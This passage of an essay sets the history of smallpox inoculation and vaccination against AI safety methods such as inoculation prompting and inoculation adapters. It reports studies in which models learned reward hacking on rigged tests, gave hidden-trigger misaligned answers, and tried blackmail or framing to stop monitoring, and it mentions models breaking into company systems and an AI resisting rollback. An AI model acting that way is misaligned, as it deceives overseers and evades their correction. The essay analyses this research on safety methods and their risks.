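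The inoculated models looked safe with no system prompt, but they gave misaligned answers at a substantial rate when given the harmless instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not do this under the same instruction, so the instruction alone could not explain the result.

Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary training examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten copies with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with no system prompt, seven of the ten identified themselves as Hitler at most 1% of the time.

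When the researchers put the training prompt back, the rate rose to almost 100%. Some copies reached 90% under "When roleplaying, be funny!", while others stayed at zero. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. Under such prompts, the inoculated model was worse than the untreated one, which had a rate of 31%. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under system prompts very close to the one used in training.

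This matters for real products because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training, as Dubiński and colleagues note. But Anthropic's models learned from answers they had written themselves, with their reasoning included, while most of these experiments used answers from elsewhere. To get closer to Anthropic's setup, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers.

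When a model was trained on its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer caused any misalignment. The exact training prompt still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way. In other experiments, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The experiments used OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models, so they do not establish how often Claude misbehaves under such prompts.

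Dubiński and colleagues found that the technique often removes misbehaviour under ordinary prompts and can reduce it even when a cue is present. They do not advise developers to abandon it, but they warn against relying on a clean test result. A developer who knows about the cues can search for them, but has no reason to do so after seeing only the score on ordinary prompts.

### Inoculating without a prompt

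If inoculation works by reducing the pressure to learn a behaviour, a developer should be able to inoculate a model without telling it anything. In June 2026 Riché and colleagues did this with an adapter, a small, removable set of extra weights. They trained one adapter on examples of the bad behaviour alone and attached it to the model. They kept it fixed while they trained a second adapter on data that mixed good and bad behaviour, then removed the first and kept the second. Because the first adapter already supplied the bad behaviour, training put less pressure on the second to learn it.

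Adapters also work where prompts cannot. A model trained to refuse hate speech will refuse an inoculation prompt that requests it, and no prompt can make a model use a skill it lacks. To test the second case, Riché and colleagues trained models on French text encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, aiming to teach them to answer in French but not to use the cipher. With inoculation adapters, the models learned to answer in French without reliably picking up the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French words. With an inoculation prompt instead, the models still learned the cipher.

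The study covered nine setups and five model families. On average, the plain adapter and two variants gave the best observed trade-offs between keeping good behaviour and suppressing bad, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much better they were than prompts. The plain adapter created far fewer unexpected cues than inoculation prompting but preserved less of the wanted behaviour. The variants that preserved more of it also created more cues.

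An adapter contains no instructions, so the model cannot learn from it that cheating is allowed. This is evidence that inoculation can work without giving a model an accurate understanding of its situation. Such an understanding may still help in reinforcement learning, which these experiments did not include.

### A belief that did not protect

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the importance of that understanding in a reinforcement learning experiment. They asked whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance, by teaching it that reward hacking was acceptable, without changing the later training. They first reproduced Anthropic's result on another model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail and the model had to cheat to score well. It learned to cheat almost every time and became more misaligned.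 When they added a prompt with the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment stayed close to that of models that had not learned to cheat.

They then tried to teach the model the same idea before this training. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as invented articles, that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. After training on these documents, the model described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning and in debate. It also gave more lenient assessments of its own cheating.

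But when this model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had neither documents nor an inoculation prompt. Jose and Stastny scored each run by averaging ten measures, including how often the model tried to frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, with higher scores being worse. The four runs with the implanted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents made no difference, the probability that all four runs with the belief would outscore all five without it is 1/126, or about 0.008.

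Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with bad character from its original training. They tested this by trying to create a new association, using another set of documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Models trained on those documents adopted that style of moral reasoning after they learned to cheat. The method could add a new association, but at this scale it could not break an existing one and may have strengthened it.

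The result also complicates the simplest account of reduced pressure. The documents made the model learn to cheat sooner, so cheating had presumably become less surprising to it, yet the misalignment spread further. A developer can remove a prompt or an adapter after training, while an implanted belief stays in the weights. That difference might explain the contrast, but the experiment did not test it separately. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and they acknowledge that developers' own training on written principles is much larger and might work better.

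The implanted belief had also passed every test that involved questioning the model about it. Jose and Stastny found the harm only by continuing to the next stage of training and measuring the outcome, which showed that their hypothesis about that stage was wrong.

### When there was little misbehaviour to prevent

Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's work with openly available models and found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026) reports tests of six versions of the training prompt on Olmo-7B, with one training run for each. Some versions encouraged hacking, others discouraged it, and one did not mention it. The model learned to hack under all six, soonest when it was asked to. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, the rates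 were highest with inoculation prompts.

This is weak evidence that the prompts did harm. With a single run, we can't distinguish a prompt's effect from ordinary variation between runs, and in Jose and Stastny's experiment identical training gave scores that differed by more than 0.1. There was also little misalignment to prevent. In two other Olmo-7B runs, where the prompt described the hacks but told the model not to use them, the model misbehaved 18% of the time on one test but no more than 3.5% on any of the other three. When a commenter asked how to read the inoculation result, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

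William Watson faced a similar difficulty in 1767, when deaths after variolation were too rare for him to compare. If a model barely develops emergent misalignment, a developer cannot use it to test whether an inoculation prevents the problem. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports hacking without the severe consequences. Part of what remains unknown is why some models become broadly misaligned and others do not. If the answer depends on what a model already associates with cheating, as Golechha and colleagues suspect, developers may have to test inoculation prompting again on each new model.

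### Tests that began with a suspicion

Dubiński and colleagues found the side effects of inoculation prompting by testing outcomes, but not by repeating the tests that had first made it look successful. They used the standard set of eight questions, on topics such as making money quickly or relieving boredom. Repeating those questions without a system prompt would only have confirmed a rate close to zero. They suspected that the models had learned to respond to features of their training, and found the problem by adding those features to the test.

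The suspicion came partly from a result that Tan and colleagues reported in October 2025 and called mysterious. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still produce broad misalignment, although they had never used that sentence in training. Riché and Warncke's irrelevant prompts came from a similar idea, that a fixed sentence might act as a cue regardless of its meaning. All of these researchers could learn what they needed from the models' answers without tracing the computations that produced them.

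They needed about as much theory as the doctors who traced syphilis to lymph. Those doctors knew that the disease passed from person to person, so they asked who had supplied the lymph. Parents at Rivalta could see that their children were ill without any theory, but a model that misbehaves only under certain prompts gives no sign of it until someone uses one. AI developers therefore depend more on guessing the harm in advance, and will tend to miss the kinds that no one has thought of.

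Even a rough account of the cause can also suggest a remedy. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model that sees the same instruction in every example never learns how to behave without it. They took the 5% of examples that contained only good behaviour, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The remaining examples kept the inoculation prompt. Across six setups, the bad behaviour appeared much less often under prompts that did not ask for it, and the models kept more of the good behaviour than with standard inoculation.

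The remedy is incomplete, because the models still misbehaved when asked to, and they misbehaved on ordinary prompts more often than models trained only on good examples. The remedy also relies on the developer to recognise good examples. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately let bad examples into the set they treated as clean, the unwanted behaviour spread to many more prompts. Wrongly treating good examples as bad did little damage, so developers should leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

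## What is the alternative, and who bears the risk?

By Jurin's count, variolation killed about one patient in fifty, a risk people could accept only because smallpox was far deadlier. Whether a dangerous intervention is worth using depends on what will happen without it and who will be harmed if it goes wrong. In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to determine whether inoculation was worth the risk by calculating how much longer people would live if doctors inoculated every child at birth.

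### Bernoulli's calculation

Bernoulli wrote for the Academy of Sciences in Paris, where inoculation was still controversial. His paper is available in English, with a commentary by Sally Blower, as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004). He needed only rates for his analysis, and he called inoculation's good results "a phenomenon which I have no intention of explaining".

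He assumed that smallpox each year infects one in *n* of the people who have not yet had it, and kills one in *m* of those it infects, whatever their age. He then followed a group of children born at the same time. When they are *x* years old, ξ (xi) of them are still alive, and *s* of those have not had smallpox.

Let *p* be the share of the living who have not had smallpox, or *s*/ξ. Infection lowers this share by *p*/*n* a year. Smallpox deaths raise it slightly, because they reduce the total number alive. Bernoulli assumed that other diseases kill people who have had smallpox and people who have not at the same rate, so those deaths leave the share unchanged. This gives:

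rate of change of *p* = −*p*/*n* + *p*²/(*mn*)

At birth nobody has had smallpox, so *p* starts at 1. The solution is:

*s* = *m*ξ / (1 + (*m* − 1)e^(*x*/*n*))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Bernoulli thought that 8 was the best value for both *m* and *n*. He took ξ from a table of deaths in Breslau by the astronomer Edmond Halley, and assumed 1,300 births. In that table 661 children are alive at age ten, so the number who have not had smallpox is:

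*s* = (8 × 661) / (1 + 7e^(10/8)) ≈ 5,288 / 25.43 ≈ 208

The other 453 have had the disease and survived. Bernoulli used such figures to work out how many people smallpox killed each year, and then how many would be alive if it killed nobody.

| Age | Alive, with smallpox | Of these, never had smallpox | Alive, if nobody died of smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 732 | 416 | 780 |
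| 10 | 661 | 208 | 728 |
| 20 | 598 | 56 | 678 |

Bernoulli added up all the years the group would live and divided by 1,300. The average life was 26 years and 7 months with smallpox, and 29 years and 9 months without it. If inoculation killed one newborn in 200, the average would still be 29 years and 7 months. At the 2% death rate in Jurin's count, it would be about 29 years and 2 months. He found that inoculation would have to kill about one child in 9.4 to cancel the gain.

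Bernoulli knew that keeping his rates constant across ages was a simplification, but doctors had not recorded the ages of their smallpox patients. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, use later figures to show how inaccurate the rates were. In Verona, smallpox was most deadly to infants and least deadly at around fifteen. In The Hague, the risk of catching it seems to have peaked at about seven. Bernoulli also assumed that inoculation protected people for life. These errors change the size of the gain, but the gap between one death in 50 and one in 9.4 gave him a large margin for error.

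### D'Alembert's objection

The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert criticised the paper before the Academy in November 1760. He was not against inoculation, and told Voltaire he had set out to prove only that its supporters reasoned badly.

D'Alembert's main complaint was that average lifespan is a poor guide to a personal choice. In *On the Duration of Life* (1768), he imagines a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live for another hundred years. The average player gets fifty more years, which is more than most people can expect, yet hardly anyone would play. Inoculation had the same structure on a smaller scale. The patient ran a risk of perhaps one in 300 of dying within a month, in return for extra years that d'Alembert placed at the end of life, when infirmity would make them worth less. He thought nobody knew how to weigh that risk against those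 years.

According to the historian David Spadafora, d'Alembert argued that two people told they would die of smallpox in twenty years might value those years quite differently, depending on their age, temperament and dependants. A father's decision about his son would depend on whether he loved him "as his son or as his heir". D'Alembert also passed on to Voltaire a story about a doctor in Clermont who inoculated his own son. The boy died, and the father then died of remorse. D'Alembert said that even if the story was true, it would not settle the question.

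The lottery shows that people can reasonably refuse a gamble that improves their average outcome. But most people would have gained nothing from inoculation, because smallpox would not have killed them, while a minority would have gained decades. In Bernoulli's table, more than half of the smallpox deaths before age 24 happened before age five. D'Alembert was therefore wrong to picture the benefit as a few years added to everyone's old age.

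For a child, the danger of waiting was not very distant either. On Bernoulli's figures, someone who had not had smallpox had a one-in-eight chance of catching it in a given year and then a one-in-eight chance of dying, which makes one in 64. The time needed to run the same risk as d'Alembert's inoculation is:

(1/300) ÷ (1/64) ≈ 0.21 years

That is about eleven weeks, or about fifteen months if inoculation killed one in fifty. D'Alembert's objection is therefore weak for a small child in a city where smallpox was always present, but much stronger for an adult in a village the disease seldom reached, who might well never have caught it.

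D'Alembert was also right that a government and a parent may want different things. He imagined a state that would sacrifice one citizen in five to keep the rest healthy until the age of 100, which hardly exaggerated Bernoulli's reasoning. Bernoulli argued that society would benefit even if inoculation killed 100 newborns in every 943, a rate that would leave the average lifespan unchanged. There would be fewer young children, but 576 of the original 1,300 would reach the age of 25, compared with 565 without inoculation. Bernoulli wrote that the loss "would fall solely on children useless to the State", but a parent had no reason to accept that calculation.

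### The danger to other people

Both men mostly discussed the risk to the person inoculated. But variolated patients could also give smallpox to people who had not agreed to the risk, as Mary Batt did to six of her family's servants.

Bernoulli tried to estimate this danger. According to Blower's commentary, he expected that inoculating everyone would produce 13 inoculated cases for every 8 natural cases then occurring. He assumed that an inoculated case was 13 times less severe and four times less likely to spread, because it produced fewer pustules. He concluded that natural smallpox was the greater source of infection by a factor of (8 × 13 × 4) ÷ 13 = 32.

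The severity and spread used in this estimate were little more than guesses. The estimate is also for a population in which everyone is inoculated, so that soon nobody is left to infect. In practice, a few families paid for the operation while their neighbours stayed unprotected.

Jurin's figures give a rough idea of how much spread would have cancelled the benefit. They imply that variolating 1,000 people past infancy would save about 100 lives on balance. If smallpox killed one in six, 600 additional infections would kill 100 people. Variolation would therefore have done more harm than good if each patient caused, on average, more than 0.6 infections that would never otherwise have happened. This was unlikely in a large city, where most people caught smallpox sooner or later, but in a village free of the disease, a single patient could start an outbreak.

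The physician David Hartley thought a town could avoid the problem by acting together, but he did not persuade Bury St Edmunds during its 1733 epidemic. He supposed that 3,000 residents had not yet had smallpox, and expected about 60 to die if all of them were inoculated, compared with 500 if none were. His opponent Martin Warren replied that only 124 of 1,683 local patients had died. At that rate smallpox would kill about 220 of the 3,000, still far more than 60. Warren then excluded 79 of the deaths, for reasons such as poverty and old age, which would reduce the 220 to about 80. The comparison also assumed that everyone would catch smallpox if not inoculated, but some of the 60 killed by inoculation might otherwise have avoided the disease or survived it.

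Later in the century, some English towns and villages inoculated nearly everyone at risk at once. Dimsdale's *Thoughts on General and Partial Inoculations* (1776) outlined one plan for the poor of small towns and villages and another for the poor of London. In 1763, the chief law court in Paris temporarily restricted inoculation during an outbreak that some people blamed on the practice.

Historians generally think that inoculating a whole community reduced deaths in small English towns, but they disagree about large ones. Peter Razzell has argued that inoculation considerably reduced smallpox deaths even in London. Romola Davenport and other historians doubt that enough people in the big cities were inoculated. The disagreement is hard to resolve because few records show how many people had been inoculated or where later victims caught the disease.

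### From a private choice to a legal duty

Vaccination removed the danger of infecting other people with smallpox, as long as the lymph was pure. Variolation, which killed one patient in several hundred, had been an excellent choice when the alternative was smallpox, but it became a bad one once people could be given cowpox instead. Arthur Boylston notes that people came to see variolation as dangerous and outmoded, although the operation itself had not changed. Parliament banned it in 1840, and the same law offered the poor free vaccination.

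The 1853 law went further and required parents in England and Wales to have their babies vaccinated, usually within three months of birth, or pay a fine. From 1867 the authorities could prosecute the same parents repeatedly, and from 1871 every district had to employ officers to enforce the law.

The best argument for compulsion is that vaccination protects other people too. Suppose that one smallpox patient infects *R*₀ others when nobody is immune. If a share *c* of the population is immune, the patient infects only *R*₀ × (1 − *c*) people, and the disease dies out once this number is below one. The share that has to be immune is therefore:

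*c* = 1 − 1/*R*₀

Blower cites estimates of *R*₀ for smallpox from 3.5 to 12, which mean that 71% to 92% of people must be immune to stop the disease from spreading. Parents who refused vaccination could benefit from their neighbours' immunity while sparing their own child the risks of the procedure. But if too many refused, smallpox would keep spreading, including among people whose vaccination had failed. Victorian officials did not have the formula for this threshold. Because protection faded, vaccinating infants alone could not keep the immune share high enough.

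Opponents began to organise national leagues in the 1860s. Some denied that vaccination worked, and others objected to the state ordering an operation on a healthy child. They could point to real harm, including cases of syphilis from infected lymph. Repeated fines also fell hardest on the poor, because wealthy parents could pay them. In March 1885 tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Leicester, which had come to rely on reporting cases quickly, isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. Leicester's policy offered an alternative to compulsory vaccination besides letting smallpox spread.

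A Royal Commission examined the dispute from 1889 to 1896. It concluded that vaccination made people less likely to catch smallpox and made the disease milder in those who did. It thought protection was strongest for about nine or ten years and then declined quickly, and it recommended revaccination. Two members disagreed with the majority's defence of vaccination. The commission also recommended ending repeated penalties and exempting parents who honestly objected. Parliament created such an exemption in 1898.

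The commission had far better evidence of benefit than Jenner did, and by then several generations had been able to see the results for themselves. It still did not think the evidence justified forcing every parent to comply. People who bear the risk of an AI safety technique usually have much less to go on, and they cannot apply for an exemption.

### When the developer creates the hazard

Smallpox was killing people whether or not doctors intervened, but a developer who applies a safety technique to a new AI model is usually reducing a danger that the developer is about to create. The technique's benefit therefore depends on what the developer would have done without it.

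Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing some serious accident, and a safety technique reduces this to 1%. If the company was going to release the model anyway, the technique removes nine percentage points of risk. If the company would otherwise have kept the model off the market, the technique makes the release possible and adds one percentage point. In general, where *q* is the probability that the company would have released the model without the technique:

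change in risk = 1% − (*q* × 10%)

With these numbers, the technique reduces the total risk only if *q* is above 10%. A less effective technique needs a higher *q*. If it reduced the risk only from 10% to 5%, the company would have to be at least 50% likely to release the model anyway.

A test on two copies of the model can measure the drop from 10% to 1%, but not *q*, which depends on the company's plans, its competitors and the law. The calculation also leaves out the good the model might do and what other companies would do without it. If customers would otherwise use a competitor's more dangerous model, a release that adds some risk could still reduce total risk. Every company can make this argument about its competitors, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the competitor's model is more dangerous and that customers would switch to it.

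### The climbing argument

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, arguing that safety techniques can increase the total danger even when they work as intended. They ask the reader to imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it would not stop her from eventually falling. A fall now might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

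They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

- A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of that first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

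If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to measures like sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising doesn't help the instruments become more dangerous. Vaccination is exempt for the same reason. The nearest smallpox counterpart would be a vaccination that wore off and only postponed the disease until adulthood, when it could be deadlier than in the teenage years. But doctors found that smallpox after vaccination was usually milder.

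One weakness of the argument is its focus on the first failure. Suppose a failure in year n causes n units of harm. Without safety measures, AI fails every year for ten years, and the total harm is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. With them, it fails only in years five and ten, for a total of 15. The first failure is five times as bad, but the total harm is less than a third as large.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack much larger, but it is still obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure that later AI disasters will happen regardless of earlier ones. A small disaster might lead people to protect themselves against a larger one. AI that seems safe might also attract more investment,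 which would bring the worst disaster sooner.

The argument therefore depends on whether an early failure would slow AI development or change its direction. Unlike a fall that ends a climb, an accident at one company does not stop the others. After its models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, Anthropic built a new test and better monitors, and kept developing more capable models. This suggests that small failures lead to repairs rather than halt development. But these incidents were far less serious than the failures Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, so they are weak evidence about what people would do after thousands of deaths.

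Others reject the premise that a serious failure is certain. If each generation of AI can do twice as much damage as the previous one, the expected harm still falls as long as developers more than halve the chance of failure each time. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can continue to do this. Fallible programmers, regulators and off switches limit how reliable safety measures can become. Near-perfect safety also requires more and more precision, while causing damage requires none. Even if AI itself helps with safety, its ability to do harm might exceed its ability to prevent harm for a time, and one such period could be enough for a serious failure. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't establish that failure is certain, because they include no estimate of how reliable safety measures can become or need to be.

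Developers can also try to limit the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures to do this are useful unless they encourage faster development. But they warn that such measures may make the time of failure less predictable, which is harmful when the potential damage is growing quickly. If harm is the square of the year, a failure in year five causes 25 units of harm. An equal chance of failure in year one or year nine has the same average date but an expected harm of (1 + 81) ÷ 2 = 41. A measure that also halved the damage would reduce this to 20.5, so it would be worth having despite the uncertainty.

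The most practical reply is that nobody has to keep building more powerful AI. The argument is a comparison between using safety measures and using none, with the decision to build more powerful AI counted as a consequence of using them. A developer could use a technique on its current models without treating the better scores as permission to build or release a more dangerous one. Governments could require this if companies would not do it voluntarily. The argument is strongest against techniques that mainly make a model acceptable to customers and regulators, and weakest against those that contain damage without making the model easier to sell.

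### Models already in use

When people are already using a model, the baseline is closer to that of smallpox. If a chatbot sometimes helps users plan crimes, the alternative to an unexplained fix is usually the same chatbot with its fault. The developer can estimate the harm from actual use, and waiting for an explanation leaves people exposed. The results-first view makes the most sense here, provided the developer keeps looking for side effects like the hidden cues that inoculation prompting can create.

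A developer can still withdraw the product, an option Jenner lacked. Withdrawal can have drawbacks, since customers may depend on the product and competitors may replace it. But a company should compare it with both keeping the faulty model and deploying the repaired one, because withdrawal might protect people best.

Models whose weights anyone can download are more like smallpox in this respect, because nobody can recall every copy. But the original developer can't apply new safety training to those copies either. People have to protect themselves in other ways, such as fixing the software flaws that the models could exploit. The comparison with vaccination is fairly good for these defences, since the danger will exist whether or not anyone adopts them.

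### Scale and consent

Early variolation was slow and local. A surgeon operated on one patient at a time, and a bad batch of matter harmed that surgeon's patients and the people around them. An AI developer can give the same model to millions of users in a day. Every copy has the same weights, so a fault in one copy can appear in any other under the same conditions. The scale also makes it easier to collect evidence, because a failure that happens once in a million conversations could show up within a day.

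Smallpox doctors had a poor record on consent. The Newgate prisoners agreed in exchange for their freedom, and nobody asked the children at the Foundling Hospital. Most patients were children whose parents chose for them. But the person who took the risk of inoculation was usually the one who would gain from it. With AI, the developer earns the money, users get most of the direct benefit, and some of the harm falls on other people. The companies that the models broke into in 2026 were in much the same position as Mary Batt's servants, since they had not agreed to take part in a safety test.

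Asking everyone for permission is impractical when the possible harm is spread across a whole society. Governments normally handle such risks by setting rules and making those who create the danger pay for the damage. Compensation gives a company a reason to be careful about harms it could afford to pay for, but it is much less useful against a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to compensate.

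### Reversibility and time for correction

Doctors could not undo a vaccination, and their mistakes killed or injured some people, but they could still correct the practice. They introduced revaccination, switched to calf lymph and abandoned variolation.

AI is easier to correct in one way, because a developer can keep the old weights and restore them within hours if a new safety technique turns out to be harmful. But restoring the weights does not recover stolen data or remove malicious software from other people's computers. Restoring them might also be impossible if a very capable AI resisted, which is what concerns Yudkowsky and Soares. Past successful corrections give little reassurance about that kind of failure.

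Doctors also had decades. Forty-two years passed between Jenner's *Inquiry* and the ban on variolation, and German armies took about thirty years to adopt revaccination. The smallpox virus changed little in that time, so what doctors learned from one generation of patients still applied to the next. AI developers may replace a model within months, before anyone has seen how its safety training holds up over long use.

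Faster progress would make this problem worse. Suppose it takes six months of use to discover a fault in a safety technique, and models begin to improve twice as fast. By the time developers find the fault, their newest models will have advanced as far as they used to in a year.

The automated agents fixed well-defined failures, which suggests that faster AI research could speed up safety work too. But some evidence takes a fixed amount of time to collect. More computing power would not have let Jenner find out in 1798 whether James Phipps would still be immune in 1818, and it will not let developers find out in advance how people will use a model over the next year.

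A developer can delay its next model until it has seen how the last one behaves, whereas smallpox doctors could not delay the disease while they found out how long vaccination lasted. The developer can also release a model to a small number of users first and expand access as evidence comes in. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. That is a reason for governments to set the pace for all developers, especially when the only evidence for a technique is that it has worked so far.

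## What did understanding add when it came?

By the time scientists accepted germ theory, doctors already had most of what they needed to control smallpox. By keeping records of their patients, they had learned to revaccinate people and to grow vaccine lymph on calves. Sweden recorded about 12,000 smallpox deaths in 1800, shortly before vaccination arrived, and 11 in 1822. The comparison exaggerates the vaccine's effect because 1800 was an epidemic year and 1822 a quiet one, but smallpox never again killed as many Swedes in a year as it did in 1800.

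For 87 years after Jenner's *Inquiry*, smallpox was the only human disease with an established vaccine, and attempts to copy the method for syphilis failed. Germ theory therefore contributed most to preventing other diseases.

### From one vaccine to a method

Jenner was lucky that smallpox had a mild relative in cows. A doctor who wanted to prevent cholera or rabies had no reason to expect a mild relative of either disease, and no way to look for one.

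Louis Pasteur found a way to make a vaccine from the dangerous microbe itself. In 1879 and 1880 his laboratory was growing the bacteria that cause chicken cholera. Cultures left exposed to air for weeks or months became much less deadly. Hens injected with an old culture became slightly ill, recovered, and then resisted a fresh culture that killed other hens. Pasteur concluded that he could weaken a microbe on purpose and use it as a vaccine.

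Pasteur turned next to anthrax, which kills sheep and cattle. In May 1881, on a farm at Pouilly-le-Fort, his team vaccinated 24 sheep twice, left another 24 unvaccinated, and then infected all of them. Two days later the vaccinated sheep were alive and the others were dead or dying. Pasteur let people believe that he had weakened the bacteria in the vaccine by exposing them to air. His notebooks, which historians studied a century later, show that he had used bacteria treated with potassium dichromate.

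Pasteur did not know how vaccines protect. He first thought that the weakened microbes used up some nutrient in the body that a later infection would need. In 1886 the American researchers Daniel Salmon and Theobald Smith protected pigeons with heat-killed bacteria, which could not have used up a nutrient. Pasteur also weakened anthrax by growing it at 42 to 43°C, without knowing why this worked. In the 1980s researchers found that at such temperatures the bacterium can lose a ring of DNA that carries the genes for its toxin.

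Pasteur never isolated the rabies microbe, because the virus was too small to see through his microscopes and would not grow in his flasks. He assumed it existed, passed it from rabbit to rabbit, and dried the infected spinal cords to weaken it. In July 1885 he treated Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old bitten by a rabid dog, with a series of injections made from fresher and fresher cords. Meister survived, but this was weak evidence because many people bitten by rabid dogs never develop the disease. A few months earlier in Spain, the doctor Jaime Ferrán had begun injecting people with live cholera bacteria. By 1900 doctors also had vaccines made from killed bacteria against cholera, typhoid and plague, though these protected people less reliably than smallpox vaccine did.

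Researchers went from one human vaccine to five in about fifteen years, even though their explanations of immunity were wrong or missing. They needed only the idea that each disease has its own microbe, which they could keep alive and alter in a laboratory. But the idea did not guarantee success. Robert Koch had discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, yet the cure he announced in 1890 helped few patients and killed some. Syphilis still has no vaccine, although researchers have known which bacterium causes it for more than a century.

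### Improving the vaccine itself

Calf lymph had removed the danger of syphilis, but it contained bacteria from the calf's skin because producers scraped it from sores there. Some producers had mixed it with glycerine since the 1860s, mainly to stretch the supply. In 1891 the English doctor Sydney Copeman reported that glycerine also killed most of the bacteria. He spread samples on plates of jelly, where each living bacterium grows into a visible colony. Hardly any colonies grew from lymph that had spent several weeks in glycerine, but the lymph still worked as a vaccine.

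Copeman did not know what the vaccine's active ingredient was. He needed only to count the bacteria on culture plates and check that the vaccine still took. Without the plate counts, producers had good reason to prefer the freshest lymph, which contained the most bacteria.

Investigators still needed case records after bacteriology arrived. In 1901 nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after vaccination. Scientists had isolated the tetanus bacterium twelve years earlier, so they knew what to suspect. But the bacteriologist Joseph McFarland based his case against the vaccine on reports of tetanus from many places, which showed that most of the patients had received one manufacturer's product. Doctors had used the same method to trace syphilis to vaccine lymph.

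Measuring the vaccine's strength depended more heavily on laboratory science. Early vaccinators could judge a batch only by using it and seeing whether it took. In the early 1930s the American pathologist Ernest Goodpasture and his colleagues grew the virus on a membrane inside fertile hens' eggs, where a single infectious particle can produce a visible spot, or pock. A laboratory could then dilute a vaccine, put a little on several eggs and count:

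infectious units per millilitre = average pocks per egg × dilution ÷ millilitres put on each egg

Suppose a technician dilutes a vaccine a million-fold, puts 0.1 millilitres on each egg and counts an average of 12 pocks per egg. The undiluted vaccine contains 12 × 1,000,000 ÷ 0.1 = 120 million units per millilitre, which passes the World Health Organization's minimum of 100 million. When the eradication campaign intensified in 1967, much of the vaccine made in countries that still had smallpox fell short of this standard.

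Heat was another problem, because liquid vaccine could lose its strength within days in the tropics. French and Dutch producers had made dried vaccines early in the century, but their quality varied. In the early 1950s Leslie Collier, at the Lister Institute in London, developed a reliable way to freeze-dry vaccine on a large scale. He killed most of the bacteria with phenol, separated the virus from the phenol, added a partly digested protein called peptone, and dried the frozen mixture in a vacuum. The vaccine stayed potent for months in tropical heat. Microbiology allowed Collier to measure how much virus each step destroyed, but he learned that peptone protected the virus by experiment rather than from a theory of how viruses die.

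One of the eradication campaign's most useful tools did not come from microbiology. The bifurcated needle, which Benjamin Rubin of the drug company Wyeth developed in the 1960s, has two prongs that hold a small drop of vaccine between them. A vaccinator with little training could use it, and it needed only about a quarter as much vaccine as earlier methods.

### A strategy learned in the field

The campaign's original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every affected country. In December 1966 the American doctor William Foege was working in eastern Nigeria and did not have enough vaccine for that. Missionaries with two-way radios helped him learn which villages had cases. His team vaccinated people in those villages and in places where the disease seemed likely to spread next. Smallpox disappeared from the region within months, although more than half the population had not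 been vaccinated.

The formula for population immunity helps explain why this worked. If one patient infects five people when nobody is immune, 1 − 1/5, or 80%, of the population has to be immune to stop the disease. A team that finds each patient quickly can aim to protect 80% of the people that patient would otherwise infect. It might have to vaccinate a few hundred people around each case instead of 80% of a country of tens of millions.

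The strategy suited smallpox because the rash made patients easy to recognise, and people rarely spread the disease before they were visibly ill. Vaccination within a few days of exposure could still prevent the disease or make it milder. Doctors had learned all this from watching patients. The same approach would work badly against polio, because most infected people have no symptoms. In India, smallpox persisted through years of mass vaccination. The country recorded its last natural case in 1975, after health workers had begun searching for cases house to house.

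Virology mattered again near the end of the eradication campaign. In 1970 a child in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, developed what looked like smallpox in an area that seemed to be free of it. Laboratory tests showed that the child had monkeypox, which is caused by a different virus and spread less easily between people at the time. Without such tests, WHO could not have told whether animals were carrying smallpox and might bring it back.

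### What nobody knew in 1980

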